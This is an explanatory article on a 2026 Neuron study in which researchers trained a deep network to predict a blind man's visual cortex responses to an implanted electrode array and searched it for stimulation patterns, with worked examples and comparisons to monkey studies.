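# The deep-learning model that predicted visual cortex responses in the 2026 Neuron vision implant study

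## The implant, the participant and the problem of choosing stimulation

A cortical visual prosthesis is an experimental implant that sends electric current into the visual cortex, the area at the back of the brain that handles sight. It bypasses the eyes and optic nerves, so it could help people whose blindness comes from damage to them, if their visual cortex still responds to the current.

Researchers at UC Santa Barbara (UCSB), ETH Zurich and Miguel Hernández University in Elche, Spain, published a study of one such implant in the journal *Neuron*. They trained a deep neural network to predict how a blind man's visual cortex would respond to stimulation, then used it to choose stimulation that would evoke a response they had picked in advance. The paper appeared online on 7 August 2026, according to UCSB's *AI Brings Bionic Eye Research into Focus* (2026), which presents it as a proof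 of concept.

### How the implant works

In ordinary sight, the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, turns light into nerve signals, and the optic nerve carries them towards the visual cortex. A cortical prosthesis replaces those early stages. Usually, a camera captures the scene, a processor converts the image into a stimulation pattern (the choice of electrodes and the current sent through each one), and electrodes in the cortex deliver it. The *Neuron* study is about how to choose that pattern.

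When current flows, the person may see a phosphene, which is a spot, flash or shape of light that appears without light entering the eye. Herrick (2026) writes in *Deep learning refines how bionic eyes communicate with the brain* that people sometimes compare phosphenes to flashes, stars or fireworks. A phosphene's position depends mostly on the electrode's position, because the visual cortex holds a map of the visual field in which neighbouring patches of tissue handle neighbouring parts of the view. *Dynamic stimulation of visual cortex produces form vision* (2020) describes the design idea based on this map, which is that electrodes spread across it should each contribute one phosphene at a predictable place.

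Some groups lay electrodes on the surface of the cortex. Others, including the one in Elche, push fine needles into it so that the tips sit close to the neurons. Surface electrodes have needed several milliamperes to produce a phosphene, while penetrating ones need tens of microamperes (a microampere, μA, is a thousandth of a milliampere). Smaller currents spread through less tissue, so the electrodes can be placed closer together, and they are less likely to provoke a seizure.

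Penetrating electrodes can also record, because a firing neuron produces a brief voltage spike that a nearby electrode tip picks up. The 96-channel array in the *Neuron* study delivered a stimulation pattern and then recorded the evoked response, meaning the activity across the array afterwards. It could also record the activity immediately before each pattern. Without these recordings, the researchers would have known only what current they had sent and what the participant told them he saw.

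Stimulating and recording through the same electrodes is awkward. Antonio Lozano, a member of the Elche group, explained in comments on the group's 2025 study for Science Media Centre Spain's *Electrodes capable of evoking vision and adapting in real time* (2025) that stimulation leaves artefacts in the recording, which researchers have to remove by processing the signal. In an earlier Elche participant, the electrodes had an impedance of about 47 kilohms, so a current of 67 μA would put very roughly 3 volts across one of them, while the spikes the array recorded were typically around 60 millionths of a volt. UC Santa Barbara gives no details of how the teams cleaned the signal in the *Neuron* experiments.

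### The participant, the teams and the trial

The participant was a 27-year-old man who had lost his vision after a traumatic brain injury. He received the array at Hospital IMED Elche in 2024, for a planned six months. Members of UCSB's Bionic Vision Lab travelled to Spain and ran the experiments in Eduardo Fernández's laboratory at Miguel Hernández University, according to UCSB Computer Science's *AI Closed the Loop on a Vision Implant*. UCSB's account omits how long he had been blind, the make of the array and its exact position in the visual cortex.

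Each of the three institutions had a co-first author and a supervisor on the study: Jacob Granley and Michael Beyeler at UCSB, Pehuén Moure and Shih-Chii Liu at ETH Zurich, and Fabrizio Grani and Fernández at Miguel Hernández University. Beyeler's group works on computational models of artificial vision. Fernández's group brought the implant, the patient and years of experience with this kind of array.

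Herrick describes the work as part of a broader feasibility trial in Spain but doesn't name it. It is very probably CORTIVIS, because Miguel Hernández University of Elche sponsors that trial and runs it at the same hospital. The registry entry, *Development of a Cortical Visual Neuroprosthesis for the Blind*, provides for five blind volunteers aged 18 to 70, each taking part for up to six months. The trial excludes people who had fewer than twelve years of useful sight, and it has no control group. The investigators want to learn whether the implant is safe, how much current it takes to produce phosphenes, and which patterns of stimulation people can recognise.

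A larger device, the Intracortical Visual Prosthesis, is in trials in Chicago. A team led from the Illinois Institute of Technology developed this permanent wireless implant, and surgeons at Rush University Medical Center have given it to a third blind person. This recipient has 34 stimulators with 544 electrodes in all; the first two recipients had 400 and 512, according to *The Role of Scalp EEG Recordings During Cortical Visual Prosthesis Testing*. The operation took place in early May, according to Illinois Tech's *Third Successful Implantation of Wireless Visual Prosthesis Brain Implant* (2026), and Rush announced it on 29 October 2026, according to Laws (2026) in *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see*. The developers compare the resulting vision to looking through the holes of a colander, and it does not let a person recognise faces or do without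 a cane.

### The 2021 case

Fernández's group had already studied one recipient of a 96-electrode array in detail. *Visual percepts evoked with an intracortical 96-channel microelectrode array* (Fernández, Alfaro and colleagues, 2021) described a 57-year-old woman who had had no perception of light for 16 years. Surgeons placed a Utah array, a grid of silicon needles 1.5 mm long that covered 3.6 mm by 3.6 mm of cortex, in her right visual cortex and removed it six months later without complications.

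Like many blind people, the participant already saw spontaneous phosphenes. For a time after the operation they came every five to ten seconds, so at first she could hardly tell them from the stimulated ones. Learning to do so took about two months of almost daily sessions. The researchers then checked her reports by mixing 1,000 real stimulations with 500 sham ones. She reported a phosphene on 947 of the real trials and 23 of the sham trials, which is good reason to trust her other reports.

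Of the 96 electrodes, 88 reliably produced phosphenes. A standard stimulus was a train of 50 pulses lasting a sixth of a second. An electrode's threshold is the current at which the participant saw a phosphene half the time, and the mean for single electrodes was 66.8 ± 36.5 μA. Thresholds ranged from 7 to 128 μA, so a current that was ample on one electrode would have produced no phosphene on another a few millimetres away.

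When a single electrode was stimulated, she usually saw a small white point of light, which was brighter at higher currents. Stimulating several electrodes at once gave less predictable results. Fernández and colleagues stimulated 50 pairs of electrodes ten times each. She saw one phosphene, larger than either electrode produced alone, in 76.4% of the stimulations and two in the other 23.6%. When the second stimulation train came more than 250 milliseconds after the first, she saw two distinct phosphenes at least 90% of the time, even with electrodes 0.4 mm apart.

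Stimulating larger groups of electrodes sometimes produced shapes. She saw three small dots from one block of four neighbouring electrodes and a horizontal line from a set of twelve. With up to 16 electrodes, the most the stimulator could drive together, she saw some letters, including i, L, C, V and O. The researchers had not expected one of the L's, which she saw when they stimulated a group of four electrodes and a separate group of three.

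The most striking result was that she could identify letters, but in the formal tests she chose between only two candidates, such as L and C. Guessing would have been right half the time, and her success rate was always above 70%. The researchers had also selected the patterns. Many did not look like letters to her, and the researchers dropped these after a few attempts. They never found patterns for the whole alphabet. The case showed that an array of this kind can produce recognisable shapes in a blind person, but the researchers found the patterns largely by trial and error.

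### Why an electrode is not a pixel

The same input to an electrode in the cortex can produce different results, and the result also depends on what neighbouring electrodes are doing. "Engineers naturally want to treat phosphenes like pixels," Beyeler told Herrick, and pixels are easier to work with. A pixel gives the same light for the same input, whatever its neighbours are showing, so an engineer who has measured each pixel once can predict any picture on the screen by adding the pixels up.

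Electrodes do not act independently, as the pairs in the 2021 case show. If phosphenes added up, stimulating two electrodes would have produced two phosphenes nearly every time, except when the phosphenes overlapped. When the researchers stimulated four adjoining electrodes together, the mean threshold also fell to 48.0 μA, 28% below the figure for single electrodes. Whether a given current on one electrode produces a visible phosphene therefore depends on stimulation at the electrodes around it. Fernández and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Current spreads through the tissue, so neighbouring electrodes may activate some of the same cells. It can also excite inhibitory neurons, which quieten others, or passing nerve fibres that lead elsewhere. The map of the visual field may also be less orderly at the scale of a few millimetres than across the whole cortex. The researchers could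 not tell which of these explanations was correct.

Other groups have had the same difficulty with electrodes on the surface of the brain. Michael Beauchamp and Daniel Yoshor, who worked with two blind and three sighted people, said researchers had expected phosphenes to "automatically coalesce" into forms, according to Live Science's *Blind people could 'see' letters that scientists drew on their brains*. The phosphenes did not, so Beauchamp and Yoshor's team stimulated electrodes in sequence to make a moving phosphene trace the outline of a letter. Tracing takes time and suits a still letter better than a moving scene.

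Stimulating the same electrode in the same way also doesn't always have the same effect. In one 2021 experiment, the researchers sent ten identical pulse trains through one electrode, two seconds apart, at 78 μA. The neurons around it fired more in response, but the woman saw a phosphene only on the last four. DeepTech's *仿生眼迎来AI时刻* (2026), a Chinese report on the *Neuron* study, notes that the same current through the same electrode can also produce different neural activity at different times. One likely reason is that the neurons are always active, so each pulse adds to activity already under way. The teams therefore gave their network a recording of the activity just before each stimulation.

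A slower change also occurred over the last four months of the 2021 study, when the mean threshold of single electrodes rose from 64.8 to 80.4 μA. Fernández and colleagues report this as a 19.4% increase and regard the thresholds as relatively stable, but the rise is 24% of the starting value. That may well be stable enough for a safety study, but someone relying on a table of currents drawn up in the first weeks would find that many of the weaker phosphenes had disappeared.

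A table made for one person does not transfer to another either. John Pezaris, a visual prosthesis researcher at Massachusetts General Hospital, told Science Media Centre Spain that the current needed to produce a phosphene differs between electrodes and between people. Most visual implants nevertheless run open-loop, meaning they send predetermined patterns without adjusting to how the cortex responds.

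### Too many patterns to test by hand

The obvious remedy is to test the patterns on the person who will use them, which is feasible for single electrodes, though slow. If each of the 96 electrodes could take one of five current levels (a round number for illustration, not a setting from the study), there would be 480 settings to test. At one per second, with no breaks or repeats, this would take eight minutes. Real sessions take far longer because the participant has to answer and each setting needs several trials. Chris Klink of the Netherlands Institute for Neuroscience called the conventional procedure of asking the patient about every electrode incredibly tedious.

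If electrodes behaved like pixels, those 480 measurements would be enough, since the response to any combination would be the sum of its parts. Because they interact, the researcher has to test the combinations themselves, and the number of these grows very fast. For patterns that use exactly five electrodes, there are

$$\binom{96}{5} = 61{,}124{,}064$$

ways to choose the electrodes, and 5⁵ = 3,125 ways to assign the currents once the electrodes are fixed. Multiplying the two gives about 191 billion patterns.

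| Electrodes used at once | Possible patterns at five current levels | Time at one pattern per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | 8 minutes |
| 2 | 114,000 | 32 hours |
| 3 | 17,860,000 | 207 days |
| 5 | about 191 billion | about 6,000 years |

Testing every three-electrode pattern around the clock would take longer than the six months the man was due to have the implant. The count also leaves out the frequency and duration of the pulses, which affect what a person sees. It includes only one trial per pattern, although the woman in the 2021 case saw phosphenes in response to only four of ten identical pulse trains. The latest Chicago implant has 544 electrodes, which allow about 1.2 quadrillion five-electrode patterns at five levels, more than 6,000 times as many as 96 electrodes allow.

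Most of these patterns are probably of no interest, and neighbouring ones presumably have similar effects, so nobody would need to try them all. But a researcher working by hand can't reliably tell which ones to skip. The 2021 team relied on intuition about shapes, tried what looked promising and kept what worked. To do better, the researchers trained the neural network on the comparatively few patterns they had delivered, so that it could estimate how the cortex, in its state at that moment, would respond to a pattern they had never delivered.

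## The network that predicts the cortex's response

The network learned from examples that the researchers collected over about four months. On 26 days, they recorded the cortex's response to a total of 6,302 stimulations, of which 5,818 were random and 484 were structured multi-electrode ones, according to DeepTech. Each example consists of a stimulation pattern and the activity just before and after it.

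DeepTech doesn't explain what kind of structure the 484 had, how many electrodes a random pattern used or how strong the currents were.

### What random patterns teach a model

Random patterns let a model separate the effects of different electrodes, though nobody expects them to produce a recognisable shape. If the researchers had always stimulated electrodes 12 and 13 together, the recordings would show only their combined effect, not how much each one contributes. Random selection breaks up such pairings. It also protects against confusing slow changes in the cortex or the array with the effects of stimulation. If the researchers had sent only weak currents in the first month and only strong ones in the last, a model could not have separated the effect of more current from the effect of three more months in the brain.

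The 5,818 patterns are a very small share of those the array can produce. Suppose each pattern used five electrodes (a number for illustration, since the real one is missing). Each electrode would then appear in about 300 patterns and each pair in about 13, but roughly two thirds of the possible trios would never appear. The patterns would provide plenty of evidence about single electrodes and some about pairs, but the model would have to generalise to nearly all larger combinations. That can work only if the cortex responds in a fairly regular way, for instance if neighbouring electrodes have similar effects.

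Random patterns mostly produce typical responses, so a model trained on them gets few examples of unusual ones, as Minai, Soldado-Magraner and colleagues point out in *MiSO*. They first trained a model on a monkey's responses to random patterns, then used it to look for patterns that should produce unusual responses. In each of two further sessions, they delivered 80 of these patterns and 20 random ones, then retrained the model on the results. The 484 structured stimulations may have filled a similar gap in the *Neuron* data, or they may have served as a separate test.

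### Recording just after a pulse

Recording is probably the hardest part of collecting this data, since a stimulation pulse can be about 50,000 times larger than a spike. The pulse overwhelms an amplifier sensitive enough to detect spikes. The amplifier then needs time to settle, and charge left on the electrode takes time to drain away. The neurons closest to the electrode tip may well fire in the first few milliseconds after the pulse, when the recording is at its worst.

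The simplest remedy is to wait after the current stops before counting spikes. In the MiSO experiments, Minai and colleagues stimulated for 150 milliseconds and then waited 50 milliseconds. In a follow-up, they waited only 10. A longer wait gives a cleaner signal but misses more of the immediate response, so more of what is counted is the wider network's reaction. Studies with different waiting times therefore measure somewhat different things as the "response". The universities' and DeepTech's accounts of the *Neuron* experiments don't include the waiting time.

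Any artefact left in the recorded responses would also make the model look more accurate than it was, because part of the signal it predicted would come from the electronics rather than from neurons. A leftover artefact depends on the current in a regular way, so a network can easily learn to predict it. Artefact is unlikely to explain everything, though, because the recordings predicted what the participant saw better than the currents did. A signal that merely mirrored the currents should not have predicted it any better than the currents themselves.

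### Trials and days the model has not seen

The network has about 1.2 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. If each stimulation gave one response value for each of the 96 channels, the data set would hold about 605,000 values, about half the number of parameters. A network of that size could nearly memorise its training data, including the random noise. Its error on that data would then be a poor measure of how well it predicts responses to new patterns.

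The usual protection is to keep some examples out of training and measure the error on those. If the researchers hold out random trials, the model will have trained on other trials recorded the same day under the same conditions, so it can learn that day's peculiarities and use them in the test. Holding out whole days is a harder test and closer to real use, since a prosthesis has to work tomorrow with a model trained on data up to today. The strictest version would train on the earlier days and test only on later ones.

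Responses to stimulation are likely to differ between days. When Minai and colleagues stimulated through each of 96 electrodes in a monkey in five sessions, the raw responses were inconsistent between sessions, which they attributed to unstable recordings. *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology* reports that in the woman from the 2021 case, high-frequency power in the recordings and synchrony between electrodes declined gradually over six months, while low-frequency measures stayed stable. The review attributes this pattern to the cortex adapting rather than the device failing, but either would be a problem for a model trained in the first month.

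No model will predict the responses perfectly, because the same stimulation can produce different responses even when the cortex appears to be in the same state. To find out how much of the remaining error comes from the model, researchers need to repeat some stimulation patterns and measure how much the responses vary. A correlation of 0.6 between predicted and recorded responses would be poor if repeats correlated at 0.95, but excellent if they correlated at 0.65.

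DeepTech reports that the cortical activity remained predictable despite marked variation from day to day. That is encouraging, but neither DeepTech's report nor the universities' accounts include the model's accuracy on held-out data or specify whether the researchers held out trials, days or both.

### Inputs, output and training

The teams' network is a forward model, meaning that it predicts in the same direction as cause and effect, from stimulation to response. Its inputs are the stimulation pattern *s* and the pre-stimulation activity *x*. Its output is a prediction of the evoked response, written *r̂* to distinguish it from the response *r* that the array actually records:

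$$\hat{r} = f(s, x)$$

*f* stands for the whole network. Before training, its parameters are more or less arbitrary, and so are its predictions. Training repeats the same steps many times. The computer feeds in the *s* and *x* from a batch of recorded trials and compares the network's predictions with the recorded responses. It then calculates how a slight change in each parameter would affect the error, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces it.

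This requires a single number for the error, which engineers call the loss. A common choice is the mean squared error, averaged over *N* trials:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert r_i - f(s_i, x_i) \rVert^2$$

Squaring makes one large miss count for more than several small ones. The MiSO model used this loss, but the accounts of the *Neuron* study don't specify which loss the researchers used. They also omit the network type, the number of layers, how the researchers converted voltage recordings into *x* and *r*, and how long before the pulse they measured *x*. It is unclear whether they trained one network on data from all 26 days or retrained it as new data came in.

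The teams' network has about 65 times as many parameters as a plain linear model would need, which gives it room to model many interactions between electrodes. A linear model with 96 currents and 96 activity values as inputs and 96 responses as outputs would need 18,528 parameters. The network is still far smaller than a language model with billions of parameters, and an ordinary computer could run it quickly.

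### An example with two electrodes

A made-up case with two electrodes and two recording channels shows what such a model calculates. None of the numbers come from the study. Let the response be

$$r = As + b, \qquad A = \begin{bmatrix} 0.10 & 0.02 \\ 0.04 & 0.08 \end{bmatrix} \text{ per μA}$$

where *s* holds the two currents, *A* holds the effect of each electrode on each channel, and *b* is the part of the response that comes from the starting state. The units of *r* could be extra spikes in the recording window. The top row of *A* means that each microampere through electrode 1 adds 0.10 to channel 1, and each microampere through electrode 2 adds 0.02.

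With 20 μA through both electrodes and *b* = (0, 0), channel 1 gives 0.10 × 20 + 0.02 × 20 = 2.4, and channel 2 gives 0.04 × 20 + 0.08 × 20 = 2.4. If the cortex starts in a different state, with *b* = (0.4, 0), the same currents give 2.8 on channel 1 and 2.4 on channel 2.

| Currents (μA) | Starting state *b* | Predicted response |
|---|---|---|
| (20, 0) | (0, 0) | (2.0, 0.8) |
| (0, 20) | (0, 0) | (0.4, 1.6) |
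| (20, 20) | (0, 0) | (2.4, 2.4) |
| (20, 20) | (0.4, 0) | (2.8, 2.4) |

The same example can illustrate a step of training. Suppose the array records 2.6 on channel 1 when the model predicted 2.4, with 20 μA through both electrodes. Because the currents were equal, training raises both numbers in the top row of *A* by the same amount. With a step size of 0.0001, they rise from 0.10 to 0.1008 and from 0.02 to 0.0208, and the next prediction for the same currents is 2.432. That is closer to 2.6, but the model may have underestimated only one electrode's effect. Only trials with other combinations of currents, such as 20 μA through electrode 1 alone, can show which electrode it was. Thousands of random patterns provide those combinations.

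### What the linear example cannot capture

The third row of the table is the sum of the first two. Electrodes in a linear model never interact, so the model treats them much like pixels. Doubling both currents would double the response, to (4.8, 4.8), no matter how high the currents already were. But real neurons don't fire when a pulse is below a threshold, and they have a maximum firing rate.

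A nonlinear network can represent thresholds and ceilings like these, as well as interactions between electrodes. Suppose that stimulating both electrodes also excites inhibitory neurons near channel 1, which reduces the response there by 0.001 times the product of the two currents. At (20, 20), the reduction is 0.001 × 400 = 0.4, so the response falls from 2.4 to 2.0. No values in *A* could produce this while keeping the single-electrode responses correct.

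Adding the products to the linear model by hand would require millions of extra coefficients. The 96 electrodes form 4,560 pairs, so predicting 96 recording channels would need about 438,000 coefficients for pairs and almost 14 million more for trios. A neural network doesn't need a separate coefficient for every combination, because its layers build combinations from shared parts, which training adjusts to fit the interactions in the data.

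How much this helps depends on the type of brain activity. Linear models have performed unexpectedly well on recordings of the brain at rest, according to *Predictive modeling of evoked intracranial EEG response to medial temporal lobe stimulation*, which took a similar approach to the response to stimulation in people with epilepsy. The electrodes in that study pick up the combined activity of large populations of neurons, where the quirks of individual cells may average out. That is less likely for spikes recorded a fraction of a millimetre from the stimulating electrode, as the interactions in the 2021 case also suggest. A direct test would be to train a linear model on the same 6,302 stimulations and compare the errors on held-out days. The accounts of the *Neuron* study give no such comparison for prediction, so the deep network's advantage over a much simpler model is unclear.

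### What the activity beforehand adds

*Temporal Basis Function Models for Closed-Loop Neural Stimulation* (2025) gives two reasons why pre-stimulation activity can improve a prediction. First, brain activity depends on the activity just before it, with or without stimulation, so a channel that was active before the pulse will probably still be fairly active after it. Second, the response to the pulse may depend on the cortex's state when the pulse arrives.

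In the two-electrode example, *b* covers only the carry-over, adding 0.4 to channel 1 whatever the currents are. *A* has to change with the state for the response to current to differ. Suppose the cortex in the second state is also 25% more responsive to current. Then (20, 20) gives 1.25 × 2.4 + 0.4 = 3.4 on channel 1 and 1.25 × 2.4 = 3.0 on channel 2. A forward model that takes *s* and *x* together can learn both effects, whereas a linear model that adds a separate contribution from *x* can learn only the carry-over.

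The difference is visible in real recordings. *Temporal Basis Function Models for Closed-Loop Neural Stimulation* estimated how each channel's activity would have continued from the same starting point without stimulation, then subtracted that estimate from the recorded activity, which should remove most of the carry-over. What was left still depended on the starting state on 97.4% of channels, at 95% confidence. If there were no dependence, only about 5% of channels should have passed that test. A dependence detected this way can still be weak.

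According to UCSB Computer Science, the model did not have to rely on a fixed response profile because it had information about the starting state. UC Santa Barbara adds that this could help a prosthesis stay reliable as responses change from day to day. That may be true for some changes, such as drowsiness, which will probably show in the activity before each pulse, so the network can adjust. But if an electrode has become less effective at passing current into the tissue, the activity beforehand may look the same even though the cortex responds less. The model would then need new stimulation data.

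Recordings made without stimulation can also help predict its effects. In *Predicting the effect of micro-stimulation on macaque prefrontal activity*, Nejatbakhsh, Fumarola and colleagues (2024) used a monkey's spontaneous activity to infer which parts of a group of neurons influence which others. From this alone, they could predict how stimulating a single site would affect the group. They wanted to reduce trial and error, which is laborious and potentially harmful. A network like the one in the *Neuron* study needs thousands of stimulations first, so predictions from spontaneous activity could give it a head start, though predicting the effect of stimulating one site at a time is much easier than predicting the effect of stimulating many together.

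### Two forward models from a monkey

The designs of MiSO and its successor, OMiSO, are public in much more detail. Both systems use microstimulation to steer brain activity, and both are built around a forward model. The researchers tested them in macaques with a 96-electrode Utah array in the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain that helps with planning and short-term memory. Those results don't carry over directly to a blind man's visual cortex, but building a forward model involves many of the same choices in both areas.

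Each stimulation pattern in MiSO's main experiment used two of the 96 electrodes at a fixed current, which gives 4,560 possible patterns. Testing each one three times would have taken more than 30 sessions. Minai and colleagues instead trained the model on 2,122 trials from five sessions, which covered about 30% of the patterns, and used it to predict the responses to the rest.

The model was a convolutional neural network, a type common in image recognition. Its input was a 10 × 10 grid representing the electrode array, with a 1 for each stimulated electrode and a 0 everywhere else. The network passed 3 × 3 filters over the grid, which gave it information about which electrodes were neighbours. This was useful because stimulating neighbouring electrodes tended to produce similar responses. To reduce the effect of chance in a small data set, the researchers trained 50 networks on different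 random samples of the trials and averaged the predictions of the ten best.

The network's output was much simpler than a response for each electrode. The activity of neurons in a population tends to rise and fall together, so a few numbers can summarise most of it. Minai and colleagues used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds such shared patterns, to reduce the spike counts to four dimensions, and tried to control two of them. To compare sessions, they recorded some trials without stimulation in each new session, found that day's dimensions and rotated them to line up with those of a reference session. Responses that had looked inconsistent on individual electrodes became more consistent after this alignment, so the researchers could pool data from different days.

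The researchers then tested several models on patterns missing from the training data, using a larger set of 3,301 trials that covered 45% of the electrode pairs. The convolutional network predicted these better than a Gaussian process, a statistical method that assumes similar inputs give similar outputs, and better than a plain neural network with no information about which electrodes were neighbours. The plain network had only ten units in its hidden layer, so its size may also have limited its performance. But the Gaussian process, which used the electrodes' positions, also beat the plain network when the researchers stimulated one electrode at a time, which suggests that including position improves predictions.

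MiSO's forward model ignores the state of the brain before stimulation. *OMiSO* (Minai, Soldado-Magraner and colleagues, 2025) added that state to the model. The researchers stimulated five electrodes at a time, chosen from 20 candidates, which gives 15,504 possible patterns. Each electrode carried 25 μA, and the stimulation lasted 40 milliseconds. During stimulation, the monkey was remembering the location of a dot on a screen. Different locations put its prefrontal cortex in measurably different states, so the researchers could compare the same pattern's effects from different starting states.

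The OMiSO model received up to five snapshots of the preceding activity, each covering 50 milliseconds. The most accurate version combined a convolutional network for the stimulation pattern with an LSTM for the snapshots. An LSTM is a type of network that processes a sequence one step at a time. Training minimised the mean squared error, and the researchers held out each session once for testing.

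All four versions that used pre-stimulation activity predicted responses in held-out sessions better than a model given the pattern alone (p < 0.05 for each). A model given only the pre-stimulation activity did worse than the best combined one, so both inputs contributed. Minai and colleagues plot the size of the improvement but don't give a number in the text. A significant difference across six sessions is decent evidence that the starting state helps, but it doesn't show how much. The comparison also doesn't show why the predictions improved. A model could beat the pattern-only version just by learning that activity carries over from one moment to the next.

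The model that included pre-stimulation activity made better predictions, but its advantage was less clear when the researchers used the models to choose stimulation. Over 14 sessions, it came closer to the target on average, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.3). Part of the benefit may have been lost because the researchers could only approximately reverse the more complicated model to choose stimulation. OMiSO did significantly better than MiSO (p = 0.01) once it also updated itself during the session. MiSO updates itself too, but separately for each pattern, so the difference isn't due to pre-stimulation activity alone.

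Minai and colleagues also suggest that the starting state should matter less when stimulation is strong, because it could push the neurons into much the same activity wherever they began. A model could also fail if the brain enters states that were absent from the training data, as might happen in someone with epilepsy. This would be a problem for a prosthesis's forward model outside the laboratory, where users walk about, talk and get tired, because the 26 days of recording may not have included much of that.

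| | MiSO | OMiSO | *Neuron* study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and area | Macaque, prefrontal cortex | Macaque, prefrontal cortex | Blind man, visual cortex |
| Electrodes per pattern | Two of 96 | Five of 20 candidates | Not given |
| What varies | Which electrodes | Which electrodes | Which electrodes and how much current |
| Activity before stimulation | Not used | Up to five 50 ms snapshots | Used, length not given |
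| Type of network | Convolutional | Convolutional with LSTM | Deep network, type not given |
| Loss | Mean squared error | Mean squared error | Not given |

The *Neuron* teams' model also had to learn the effect of different currents, which made their problem harder in one respect. When the current is fixed, a model doesn't need to learn where an electrode's threshold lies. Minai and colleagues expected that adding different currents to MiSO would require more training data and a model that could use the similarity between nearby current levels.

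### A model built from physiology

All of these models learn from recordings of the brain that the researchers want to stimulate. In *A virtual patient simulation modeling the neural and perceptual effects*, Fine and Boynton instead built a model, which they call a virtual patient, from what physiologists already know about the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Unlike the *Neuron* network, it predicts the phosphene's position, size, shape and brightness.

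The model first adds up the current from the electrical pulses over a fraction of a millisecond, much as a cell membrane does, to calculate the strength of the spiking. It then weakens spikes that follow too soon after earlier ones, since neurons need time to recover. A slower stage adds up the result over tens of milliseconds, and a final step flattens the strongest responses. The output is a brightness that changes over time.

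For position and shape, the model uses a standard map between the visual field and the surface of V1. A point *z* in the visual field, measured in degrees from the centre of gaze, lands at

$$w = \log(z + 0.5)$$

on the cortex, apart from a scale factor. The logarithm gives the centre of gaze far more space. By this formula, the first degree out from the centre takes up about 12 times as much length of cortex as the degree between 10 and 11. Two electrodes the same distance apart will therefore produce phosphenes close together if they sit in the part of V1 for central vision, and much further apart if they sit in the part for peripheral vision.

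Each spot on the simulated cortex also has a receptive field, the patch of the visual field to which its neurons respond. These patches are larger farther from the centre of gaze. The model calculates how much current reaches each spot, which falls with distance from the electrode. It then predicts the phosphene by adding up the receptive fields, weighting each by how strongly its spot responds.

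Fine and Boynton took most of the model's values from earlier studies of monkeys and humans, and fitted a few to published stimulation data. They generally changed only one value between experiments, the electrode's sensitivity to current. Even with so few adjustable values, the model's predictions correlated well with what people in those experiments had reported. The correlations were 0.80 for how the threshold changes with pulse length, 0.77 for how it changes with frequency, 0.77 for brightness and 0.83 for phosphene size.

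Before comparing thresholds, Fine and Boynton rescaled the data from each electrode to match a standard one. That makes sense for testing whether longer pulses lower the threshold as the model predicts, but it also removes the differences between electrodes, which were large in the 2021 case. A virtual patient can't predict that electrode 37 in a particular man will need three times as much current as electrode 38, so someone has to measure it. The model also doesn't use the activity just before a pulse or account for how the cortex becomes less sensitive after several seconds of repeated stimulation.

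The *Neuron* network can learn such individual differences because the researchers trained it on the man's own responses, but this also means it applies only to his cortex and to the array where the surgeons placed it. Fine and Boynton's model can simulate an implant that nobody has built yet, so it is useful for deciding where electrodes should go before an operation, when there are no recordings to learn from. After the operation, a new user of the *Neuron* method would presumably need their own sessions of random stimulation. The first participant's sessions took 26 days, and nobody has reported how much worse the predictions would have been after five days.

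## Searching for the stimulation that gives a target response

Designers of a prosthesis start with a target response, the pattern of cortical activity they want to evoke, and have to find a stimulation pattern that will produce it. The forward model works in the other direction, predicting the response to a given stimulation pattern. The teams therefore "turned the model around", as UCSB Computer Science puts it, and searched for patterns whose predicted responses matched the target.

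A computer can easily run MiSO's model on all 4,560 electrode pairs and pick the pair whose predicted response is closest to the target. Testing the 191 billion patterns possible with five electrodes and five current levels would take more than two days for a single target, even at a million predictions a second. One of the teams' two methods was therefore gradient-based search, which starts from one pattern and improves it step by step.

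### How the search works

Whereas training adjusts the network's parameters, the search keeps them fixed and adjusts the currents. DeepTech describes the procedure only in outline, but a search of this kind normally runs as follows:

1. Fix the trained network, enter the pre-stimulation activity *x* and set the target response *r\**.
2. Choose starting currents *s*, for instance at random.
3. Use the network to predict the response, *f*(*s*, *x*).
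4. Measure the error between the prediction and the target.
5. Calculate how a slight change in each current would affect the error, and move every current a little in the direction that reduces it.
6. Go back to step 3, and stop when the error no longer falls.

The 96 effects calculated in step 5, one for each electrode, make up the gradient. The software that trains neural networks can calculate them all in a single backward pass through the network, so the computer doesn't have to change the electrodes one at a time.

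In symbols, the search tries to solve

$$\min_{s}\ \lVert f(s, x) - r^* \rVert^2 \quad \text{with} \quad 0 \le s_i \le s_{\max}$$

where *sᵢ* is the current through electrode *i* and *s*ₘₐₓ is the safety limit. A simple way to respect the limit is to reset any current that exceeds it after each step, and to set any negative current to zero. An electrode whose current falls to zero drops out of the pattern, so the same search also selects the electrodes.

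The available accounts of the *Neuron* study don't include the exact objective, so it is unclear whether every channel counted equally or whether the search also penalised high currents. A penalty matters when several patterns give the same response. Suppose only channel 1 matters in the two-electrode example, and its target is 3. Currents of (30, 0) and (20, 50) μA both give 3, but the second pair uses more than twice as much total current. A small penalty for each microampere would steer the search towards (30, 0). The teams' patterns needed less current than those from other methods, but that could be due to a penalty or just to better choices of electrodes.

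### The search with two electrodes

In the invented example, each microampere through electrode 1 adds 0.10 to the first channel and 0.04 to the second, and each microampere through electrode 2 adds 0.02 and 0.08. The target is (3, 2), the starting state is *b* = (0, 0), and the search begins at 20 μA through both electrodes.

The model predicts (2.4, 2.4), so channel 1 is 0.6 too low and channel 2 is 0.4 too high. The squared error is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. Engineers often work with half the squared error, because this removes a factor of 2 from the gradient:

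- Electrode 1: 0.10 × (−0.6) + 0.04 × 0.4 = −0.044
- Electrode 2: 0.02 × (−0.6) + 0.08 × 0.4 = +0.020

More current through electrode 1 would reduce the error, and more through electrode 2 would increase it. With a step size of 50, the search raises electrode 1's current by 50 × 0.044 = 2.2 μA and lowers electrode 2's by 50 × 0.020 = 1.0 μA.

| Steps taken | Currents (μA) | Predicted response | Squared error |
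|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (20.0, 20.0) | (2.40, 2.40) | 0.52 |
| 1 | (22.2, 19.0) | (2.60, 2.41) | 0.33 |
| 2 | (23.4, 17.8) | (2.69, 2.36) | 0.22 |
| 3 | (24.2, 16.6) | (2.75, 2.30) | 0.15 |
| 10 | (26.8, 12.6) | (2.94, 2.08) | 0.01 |
| Exact answer | (27.8, 11.1) | (3.00, 2.00) | 0 |

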